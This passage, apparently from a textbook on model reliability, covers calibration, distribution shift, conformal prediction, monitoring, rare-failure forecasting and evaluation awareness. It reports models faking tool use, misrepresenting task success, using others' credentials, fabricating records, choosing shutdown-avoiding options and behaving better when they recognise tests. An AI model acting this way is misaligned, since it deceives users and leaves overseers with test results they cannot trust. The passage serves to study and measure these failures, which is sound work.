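A more recent model was far more overconfident on far harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. They then had it work on all of them for almost three weeks. After they removed 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, 87 remained:

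| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model solved nine problems, but its stated probabilities implied it would solve about 54. The ECE was 51 points. The probabilities still ranked the problems usefully, with an AUC of 0.71. The model solved 24% of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 7% of the rest.

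The study's design probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because the model chose the problems itself and was more likely to pick those whose chances of being solved it overestimated. Similarly, the best of 50 classifiers on a test set tends to be a lucky one. The AUC is also imprecise because there were only nine solutions, some of which shared a method of proof. Even so, a mathematician could reasonably use the model's predictions to decide which problem to try first, but not to estimate the chance of success.

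### Calibration under distribution shift

Temperature scaling fits one number to data from P, so the number may not suit Q. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* with 80 distorted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, from slight to severe. In the worst quarter of these versions, the ECE was at least 29 points for an ordinary network, 18 with temperature scaling, and 11 for an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five networks. On advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration under shift worse.

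Newer systems have the same weakness. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) moved reasoning models from one group of languages to another and found an ECE of 14 points for token probabilities, which a new method reduced to 8. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports a much larger failure in a small classifier trained to read a video model's internal state and decide whether the model had seen enough to answer. The classifier's ECE was 10 to 14 points on familiar data and 81 points on an outside benchmark, where its decisions were right only 13.8% of the time. Choosing a new threshold using labels from the new data raised accuracy to 86.8%, but reversing every original decision would have given 86.2%.

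### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A model's confidence is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, so developers often try to detect those inputs first. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how unfamiliar it is and flags those that score above a threshold.

The simplest score is the model's own confidence, with low confidence marking an input as strange. This often fails because a classifier has to divide 100% among its labels, even when none of them fits. Suppose the logit for "diseased" is 10 × (brown share of the picture − 0.2), and the logit for "healthy" is 0. A leaf that is 40% brown gets a confidence of 88%, while a brown gardening glove that fills 90% of the picture gets 99.9%. The glove is further from the boundary between the two labels than any real leaf, and the formula turns that distance into confidence. Ovadia and colleagues likewise found that most of their networks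 trained on handwritten digits gave confident answers to pictures of letters.

A second kind of score measures distance inside the network. Each input produces a list of internal activations h, and training inputs with the same label tend to form a cluster around some average μ. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 to use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. If the activations are uncorrelated, its square is

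d² = Σ [(h_j − μ_j) / σ_j]²

where σ_j is the usual spread of activation j. A deviation of 5 in an activation with a spread of 5 gives a distance of 1, which is unremarkable. A deviation of 1 in an activation with a spread of 0.1 gives a distance of 10. The glove might stand out this way even though the classifier is sure about it. But training may have taught the network to ignore whatever is new about an input, and then the activations hardly move.

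Disagreement within an ensemble is a third signal. The two yellow-leaf models agree on every leaf from the nursery but disagree on a healthy leaf that lacks nitrogen, which shows that the training data did not determine the answer for that leaf. However, if both models relied on the grey bench, they would agree and both be wrong.

In the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles were usually the best method but far from sufficient. One test mixed DNA sequences from the ten kinds of bacteria the networks had trained on with sequences from 60 other kinds. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time on answers with a confidence of at least 90%. *Trust Issues* (2020) reached a similarly negative conclusion about using uncertainty estimates to detect unfamiliar cases in tabular medical data.

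When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false alarms. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the familiar ones, only about 14% of its flags are correct.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not tell the grower whether a particular prediction is right. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a dog in a raincoat, which is still a dog, from a fox shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Both are unfamiliar, but the dog has a correct label available and the fox does not. Of the gate camera's 1,000 held-out images, 100 were taken at night. A detector that flagged all of these would reject 80 correct answers to avoid 20 mistakes, and would miss the 18 mistakes the classifier made on ordinary day images. Nor would a detector flag the newsletters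 that one user wants and everyone else considers spam, because they look completely familiar.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels instead of a single one. The set is guaranteed to contain the right label with a chosen probability, even if the model's own probabilities are inaccurate. The split version determines the size of the sets using examples kept out of the training data.

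Suppose the nursery's classifier distinguishes scab, rust, mildew, fire blight and healthy leaves, and the staff will accept a 10% chance that the prediction set omits the correct label.

1. They collect 99 labelled photographs that played no part in training.
2. For each photograph, they compute a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means that the model did badly.
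3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Let's say it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, they compute the same score for every possible label and keep each label whose score is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 15%.

If the model gives a new leaf 60% for scab, 25% for rust, 10% for healthy, 4% for mildew and 1% for fire blight, the prediction set is {scab, rust}.

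The proof starts by adding the new photograph's score for its true label, which nobody knows yet, to the other 99 scores. If the new photograph was drawn in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With probability 90/100 it is among the 90 smallest, in which case it is no greater than the 90th smallest of the original 99, and the true label is in the set. Ties can only raise this probability. For n examples and an error allowance α, the rank to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

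"Just like the others" means that the 100 scores are exchangeable, so their joint distribution is the same in whatever order we list them. Independent examples from one distribution satisfy this. The proof doesn't require a good model, but a bad one produces large sets, and a set of all five labels is certain to contain the right one but doesn't help us identify it.

The 90% is an average over both possible calibration samples and inputs. For any particular 99 calibration photographs, the true figure will typically lie between 87 and 93%. If the sets contain the correct label for 97.5% of daylight pictures and 60% of those taken at dusk, the average for the growers is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. The guarantee holds, but the grower at dusk has a 40% chance that her set omits the correct label. The sets could also leave out fire blight every time, since it is too rare to affect the average.

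Nobody can guarantee 90% for each individual input without further assumptions. The calibration sample almost never contains the exact photograph being classified, so its label could be anything, as in the ten-bit world. A method that allowed for every possibility would have to include nearly every label. The staff can, however, calibrate separately for groups they name in advance. If they set one threshold with 99 daylight photographs and another with 99 dusk photographs, the guarantee holds for each group.

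### When calibration and use differ

The exchangeability assumption fails under distribution shift. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) used importance weights to adapt the method to covariate shift. The threshold becomes the smallest score t for which calibration examples scoring at most t carry at least 90% of the combined weight of all calibration examples and the new input.

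The gate camera's winter weights were 5/9 for a day image and 5 for a night image. If the calibration set has 90 day images and 9 night images, and the night images have the nine highest scores, then the ordinary threshold, the 90th smallest score, lies below all nine. Because half of the winter images are taken at night, the sets would miss the truth far more than 10% of the time. For a new night image, the weights add up to 90 × 5/9 + 9 × 5 + 5 = 100, where the last 5 is the new image's own weight. The examples up to the weighted threshold must therefore have a total weight of 90. The day images supply 50 and eight night images supply the other 40, so only one night image is left above the threshold.

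If the new input carries more than 10% of the total weight, no threshold is high enough and the set must contain every label. This is sensible for a kind of image that the calibration sample hardly covers. But the guarantee requires the true weights, which developers usually have to estimate, and it does not extend to concept shift.

A change in the software can break exchangeability even when the data come from the same source. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, aiming for prediction sets that contained the right answer 90% of the time. When the models were calibrated and used with the same settings, the sets contained it 90.2% of the time. In the main test, the deployed models stored each weight in four bits and ran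 at a temperature of 0.5. When the thresholds came from the same models under other settings, the figure fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

Temperature can do this. If the right answer's logit is 2 below that of the model's top answer, and all other answers have negligible probability, the right answer gets a probability of 12% at a temperature of 1 and 2% at a temperature of 0.5. A threshold that admits every answer above 10% would therefore include it at the first temperature but not at the second. Doula and Mühlhäuser show that one can calibrate under every setting that might occur and use the threshold that admits the most answers. This restores the guarantee for all of those settings but makes the sets larger.

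### Answering only some questions

A model can abstain instead of returning several labels. In selective prediction, it answers only when its confidence, or some other score, passes a threshold. Raising the threshold usually increases the share of answers that are right, but it lowers the share of inputs the model answers or leaves it unchanged.

When the growers' 1,000 photographs are ranked by the classifier's confidence, it makes 10 mistakes on the top 500, 30 on the next 300 and 90 on the last 200, which were all taken at dusk. If it classifies every photograph, 87% of its predictions are correct. That rises to 95% if it abstains on the last 200, and to 98% if it abstains on the last 500. This works as long as confidence tends to be higher for correct predictions than for mistakes, so even a badly calibrated model can abstain usefully. However, abstaining leaves the growers who take pictures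 at dusk without predictions.

A company may want proof that a model's precision is above some target before letting it act. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a finite sample can supply such proof. For a target of 90% at 95% confidence, 29 answered examples are enough if every answer is right, because a model with a precision of only 90% would get all 29 right with probability 0.9²⁹ = 4.7%. A model with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 answered examples to have an 80% chance of passing the test. If the company wants separate guarantees for 50 groups of users, that model needs 450 examples for each group, and a model with a true error rate of 9%, just under the 10% allowed, needs 13,407 for each.

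Raising the accuracy target can also reduce the share of requests a model can be trusted to act on. Priye and colleagues tested a language model that chose software tools and was right 83% of the time. With a single guarantee for all tools, they could certify it to act on every request at a target of 70%, on 79% of requests at a target of 80%, and on 17% at a target of 90%.

These certificates hold for the distribution that supplied the examples. Priye and colleagues tested the effect of a shift on a program that sorts customer requests by intention, with a target precision of 90%. When they raised the share of requests outside the program's scope to 30%, a label shift, precision under the old threshold fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact new shares raised precision to 93.5%, but the program then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, it answered 68.7% at a precision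 of 86.7%, below the target.

Another experiment kept the inputs the same but changed which answers were correct, so that a share of confident correct answers became errors. Reweighting cannot help because the input distribution is unchanged and every weight is 1. When the share was 5%, new labels restored precision to 91.3% with an answer rate of 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed the test, and the program had to abstain on everything. A monitor that obtained labels for 5% of the traffic was too slow to prevent harm. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a change of 2.5% in only 11.3% of cases.

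### Monitoring after release

Labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers monitor the inputs instead. A common test for drift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of one feature, such as brightness, in the old and new data. With 1,000 images in each set, a gap above about 6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. The gate camera's change from 10% to 50% night images would far exceed this threshold.

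However, statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a shift is harmful. With a million images in each set, a gap of 0.2 points is enough to produce a significant result, but it may not affect the error rate. A team that runs the test every day at the 5% level will also get about 18 false alarms a year. The test also cannot detect concept shift.

Other methods try to estimate the new accuracy itself from unlabelled inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced one called average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Using labelled data from P, the developers choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new answers above the same threshold is the estimate of the new accuracy. The nursery's model is 96% accurate on the test photographs, so the threshold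 might be 70% if 96% of those photographs have a confidence above that level. If 89% of the growers' photographs are above 70%, the estimate is 89%, 2 points more than the true 87%. Garg and colleagues reported errors two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods. They also proved that no method of this kind can work for every shift.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy on new data from how often pairs of neural networks agree, which can be measured without labels. When the accuracies of many models on old and new data fall on a line after the probit transform, the agreement rates of pairs tend to fall on nearly the same line. Suppose the agreement rates of several pairs fall on a line with a slope of 1, and agreement drops from 94% on the nursery's pictures to 84% on the growers', which is a drop of 0.56 on the transformed scale. Applying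 the same drop to a model that is 96% accurate on the nursery's pictures gives an estimate of 88% on the growers'.

Both estimates depend on something that the shift may change. Average thresholded confidence assumes that the relation between confidence and correctness stays roughly the same, and the distorted images show that this assumption can fail badly. Agreement is misleading when the networks share a shortcut, because they can all agree on the same wrong answer. Under pure concept shift, both methods would show no loss of accuracy. If the agreement rates do not form a line, developers at least know not to rely on the estimate.

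Checking a random sample of answers by hand avoids these assumptions, but it takes time. If a shift raises the classifier's error rate from 4% to 6.5%, the nursery needs about 450 new labelled photographs for an 80% chance of noticing. If one answer in 20 is checked, the classifier will have given about 9,000 answers by the time the pathologist has checked 450, including about 225 mistakes it would not have made before the shift.

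## Rare failures and forecasts of behaviour in use

Checking 450 answers can reveal that an error rate has risen from 4% to 6.5%, but has only about a 4% chance of catching a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses. Such a failure can matter, because a chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day would produce it about 1,000 times. Tests before release are much smaller than the use that follows, so a developer may see no failures and then have to decide how to interpret that result.

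Suppose 10,000 independent tests from the deployment distribution produce no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this clean record is

(1 − p)^10,000 ≈ exp(−10,000 × p)

which falls to 5% when 10,000 × p = ln 20, or about 3. Any failure rate above 3/10,000 would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. This is the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n. Here the limit is 0.03%, which at 10 million uses a day still allows up to 3,000 failures daily. Bringing the limit down to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure.

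Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 1.2% for the same record, about 40 times as high. It is looser because its margin has to hold for every error rate, including rates near 50%, where results vary most by chance.

The rule of three can also give a limit that is too low. If the 10,000 tests are 100 variants each of 100 questions, they may count as only 100 tests because variants of one question are not independent, which would raise the limit to 3%. If the tests are independent but the grading program catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles from 0.03% to 0.06%.

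### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that finds no failures is more informative if the developer also looks for queries that came close to failing. A language model draws its answers at random, so a query that gets a harmless answer in the test may get a harmful one later. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability distinguishes a query that fails once in 1,000 attempts from one that fails once in a billion, which a single answer can't do.

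Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues forecast how extreme they will be. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the logarithm of the tail is a straight line:

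ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ b − aψ

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ. In terms of p, the result is a power law:

−ln p ≈ (a constant) × n^(−1/a)

Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000. If the test had sampled only one answer per query, the behaviour would almost certainly not have appeared. The base-10 logarithm of the probability shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, as the number of queries rises tenfold from 100 to 1,000. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the worst query will have an elicitation probability of about 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

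The total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For four Anthropic models from 2024, they used up to 1,000 of the queries to predict the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

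Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate without generating any answers. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku generated hundreds of answers per query and checked them for useful information. The average error in that test was only a factor of about 1.5.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether a change in a model's instructions could make it choose options that would increase its own power or prevent a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most useful when no instruction in the test has made the model favour the bad option, and in those cases the errors were 14 points for their method and 18 for the simpler one.

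The method assumes that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. People who want harmful answers may break this assumption by changing their queries after seeing how the model responds. The forecast also relies on only ten scores and assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond them. If one query in a million contains a rare phrase that makes failure certain, the scores of 1,000 ordinary queries will not reveal it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would go far beyond their evidence.

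### Replaying real conversations

Queries that people or programs write for a test may also differ from what users ask. OpenAI's method of deployment simulation avoids this by starting from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026, describe how it works:

1. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, without identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
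2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Another model grades the reply for each of a list of unwanted behaviours. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.
4. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 behaviours, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, the last of the four, Williams and colleagues froze their predictions before they looked at the outcomes, although the predictions included a software correction made after the model's release. They analysed the earlier releases retrospectively.

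They compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test, a collection of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and with assuming that each behaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

The simulation was better than Challenging Prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%), which is barely better than chance. With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide, at 67 to 99% for the simulation and 29 to 77% for Challenging Prompts.

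The simulation did less well in the comparison with the previous rates. The table shows for how many behaviours the simulation forecast GPT-5.4's rate more closely than the alternative did. Challenging Prompts covers only nine of the 20 behaviours.

| Change in the real rate | Closer than the previous rate | Closer than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
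| By less | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All behaviours | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall than the previous rates, but the data did not support this. Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change was hard to improve on. But that forecast can never identify a change, which is what a developer most needs to know about before a release.

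Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Using the previous rates as predictions would probably have given a high correlation too, because some behaviours are always far more common than others.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At 10 million replies a day, there would be 3,520 cases a day instead of the forecast 170.

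### Old conversations or an unfaithful copy

The forecast could have been wrong because users had changed what they asked, or because the simulation did not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again, this time on the openings of its own conversations after release. The total error is then a product:

forecast / actual rate = (rate on old openings / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / actual rate)

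where both rates on openings come from the simulation. The first factor measures the effect of changed inputs, and the second measures how faithful the simulation is. For example, if the simulated rate is 4 per 100,000 on old openings and 5 on new ones, and the actual rate is 20, the factors are 0.8 and 0.25. The forecast is too low by a factor of 5, and most of that comes from the second factor. The two errors can also cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is faithful.

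The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and real conditions. With a perfect copy of the real conditions, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the public product. They say they have since fixed this.

This is good news about distribution shift, but the shift was mild because the releases were versions of one product, a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence about a model with very different abilities, which people might use for other purposes. The forecasts also apply only to the kinds of conversation in the sample, which left out business customers, file attachments and users who don't let OpenAI train on their data.

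Copying the environment is harder for an agent that edits files and sends requests over a network. The developer can't let an untested model act on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They then gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the program code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and permission to read some network services. A third model was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% when it had them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

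### Forecasts from public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat these forecasts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, instead used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations. By the rule of three, a sample this size has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs 0.003% of the time.

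The forecasts were rough but informative. About 95% of them were off by a factor of 11 or less, even though the conversations were two to three years old. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

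The forecasts were weakest for behaviour connected with tools and long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Errors for six such behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample have at most two messages from the user, so the data contain little that resembles an agent's work. A larger sample of the same conversations would not help, because it would have the same gap.

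### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, creates an unusual distribution shift. Test inputs often contain signs that real ones lack, such as an exam-like format or invented data. If the model's behaviour depends on those signs, the failure rate measured in the test applies to inputs that look like tests and may differ in real use.

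In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested whether nine models could tell test transcripts from real ones. The best scored 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect accuracy gives 1, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. Williams and colleagues later used GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It classified as tests 99 to 100% of transcripts from six groups of traditional tests, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments. If we treat GPT-5.2 as the classifier that separates traditional tests from real conversations, its average accuracy of 97% gives an estimate of 0.94 for half the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, close to the maximum of 1. The same method gives an estimate of about zero for simulated deployments, though such estimates are only lower limits.

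The effect on a measured failure rate follows from the calculation for day and night images. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 4% when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 80% of test tasks and 10% of real ones. Its failure rate is then

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.6% in the test

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 4% = 3.7% in use

so the test misses more than half of the failures. If suspicion made the agent fail more often instead of less, the test would overstate the rate.

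At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models reacted to warnings in a safety test and in comparable situations from real programming work, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0 to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of the real ones.

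The model's success depended more on how it interpreted the test than on whether it recognised that it was being tested. It succeeded in 46.1% of attempts overall. The rate was 61.3% when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. This mistake makes some sense, because a model that takes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

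These success rates alone don't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since the purpose of a test may be clearest in its easiest cases. So Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate substantially.

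*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B, an open model, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as tests of its ability than when it treated them as tests of its limits.

The size of the gap in Hsu and Arnesen's study is less certain than its explanation, because they could only roughly match test cases to real ones. If the warnings in the test were harder to interpret, the models would have done worse there even without recognising a test, just as image classifiers did worse on a slightly harder copy of ImageNet. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* points out more generally that a model can mistake a test for real use and still behave differently in real use, because the test represents the wrong situation. Hsu and Arnesen's sample was also small, with six models from one company.

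### Models that behave better in tests

Other evidence matches what most people would expect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that models showed more covert harmful behaviour when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when they strengthened it.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a more recent example. Adding one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. Across a larger set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, yet the two seemed about equally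 prone to exploiting weak grading elsewhere. The results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Besides announcing a test, the added line stated that the test measured behaviour, which comes close to giving its purpose. In Hsu and Arnesen's experiment, too, models did better once they had the correct purpose. If this is the right explanation, the direction of the error depends on how accurately the model infers what the test measures, so a developer can't correct for the error by adding a fixed margin to the measured failure rate.

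Researchers can't reliably identify the affected tests by reading the model's reasoning either. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that a model may change its behaviour after recognising a test without saying that it has recognised the test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. One proposed remedy is to suppress awareness inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists two others: making tests more like real use and keeping information about tests out of the training data.

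### What different kinds of testing can establish

In December 2026, OpenAI described three ways it measures whether its models behave as intended, each used to answer a different question: fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and adversarial search.

A fixed test gives every model the same tasks, so it is good for comparing models and for noticing when a known problem returns. Its failure rate doesn't predict the rate in real use, because the developers chose the tasks to provoke failures. It can still rank models correctly. OpenAI reports that models with better scores in the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use, even though all of them did worse in the test than in real use. Image classifiers show a similar pattern when their accuracy drops by a predictable amount, with their scores falling along lines. But a fixed test becomes less informative as newer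 models get better at recognising it, or if its tasks leak into training data.

Observing a model in use measures the real rates of its failures, including those nobody thought to test for. At OpenAI, for example, an agent took a user's request not to send chat messages to apply to security alerts as well, a misunderstanding that would have been hard to anticipate. Outsiders can also do this where the data are available. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. If the sessions are independent, the uncertainty from chance is only about 0.3 percentage points, but they came from one public collection and one organisation's own work, so the rate elsewhere could be quite different.

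When developers look for failures by observing a model in use, a failure may harm people before anyone notices it. Observation also works only if the monitor can recognise the failure. OpenAI adds that when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers cannot learn what the model would have done next. Observing a model inside the company avoids some of the harm to the public, but the company's researchers use models differently from other people.

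In adversarial search, OpenAI gives other AI agents a large amount of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. These agents change the task or the environment, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, or made up records to replace lost ones without telling the user. One confirmed case refutes the claim that a model never does such a thing. Adversarial search therefore complements ordinary questions, which can miss effects such as emergent misalignment.

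The number of failures auditors find doesn't measure how often a model will fail in use. Auditors might need 50,000 attempts to construct a situation that no user will ever meet, or only ten to find one that occurs every day. Jones and colleagues note that auditors can also miss a common failure because they look in the wrong place. A search that finds nothing is evidence only about the kinds of attempt the auditors made, and RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* points out that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources. The rule of three doesn't apply to their attempts, because each one depends on the results of earlier ones and they aren't drawn at random from use.

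Some evidence suggests that searches and ordinary conversations measure much the same thing. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often a grader found any misbehaviour in their replies to WildChat prompts. For 11 models, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in artificial conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about serious failures. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as invented facts largely determine both rankings. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about the rare failures that Petri was built to find.

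Williams and colleagues propose a way to use a targeted search to estimate how often a failure occurs in real use. The developer samples more of the conversations where the failure is likely, then corrects for the oversampling, as with importance weights. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 asks an agent to delete files, and the agent deletes the wrong ones in 20 of 10,000 such conversations. The failure rate is 0.2% within this group, so it is 0.1% × 0.2%, or two in a million, over all conversations. At 10 million conversations a day, that would mean 20 cases a day. With a plain random sample, the developer would need 1.5 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

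This calculation requires the developer to know which conversations are risky and how common they are in use. If the new model has a tool that earlier models lacked, the old conversations contain no examples of its use, and no weighting can make up for that.
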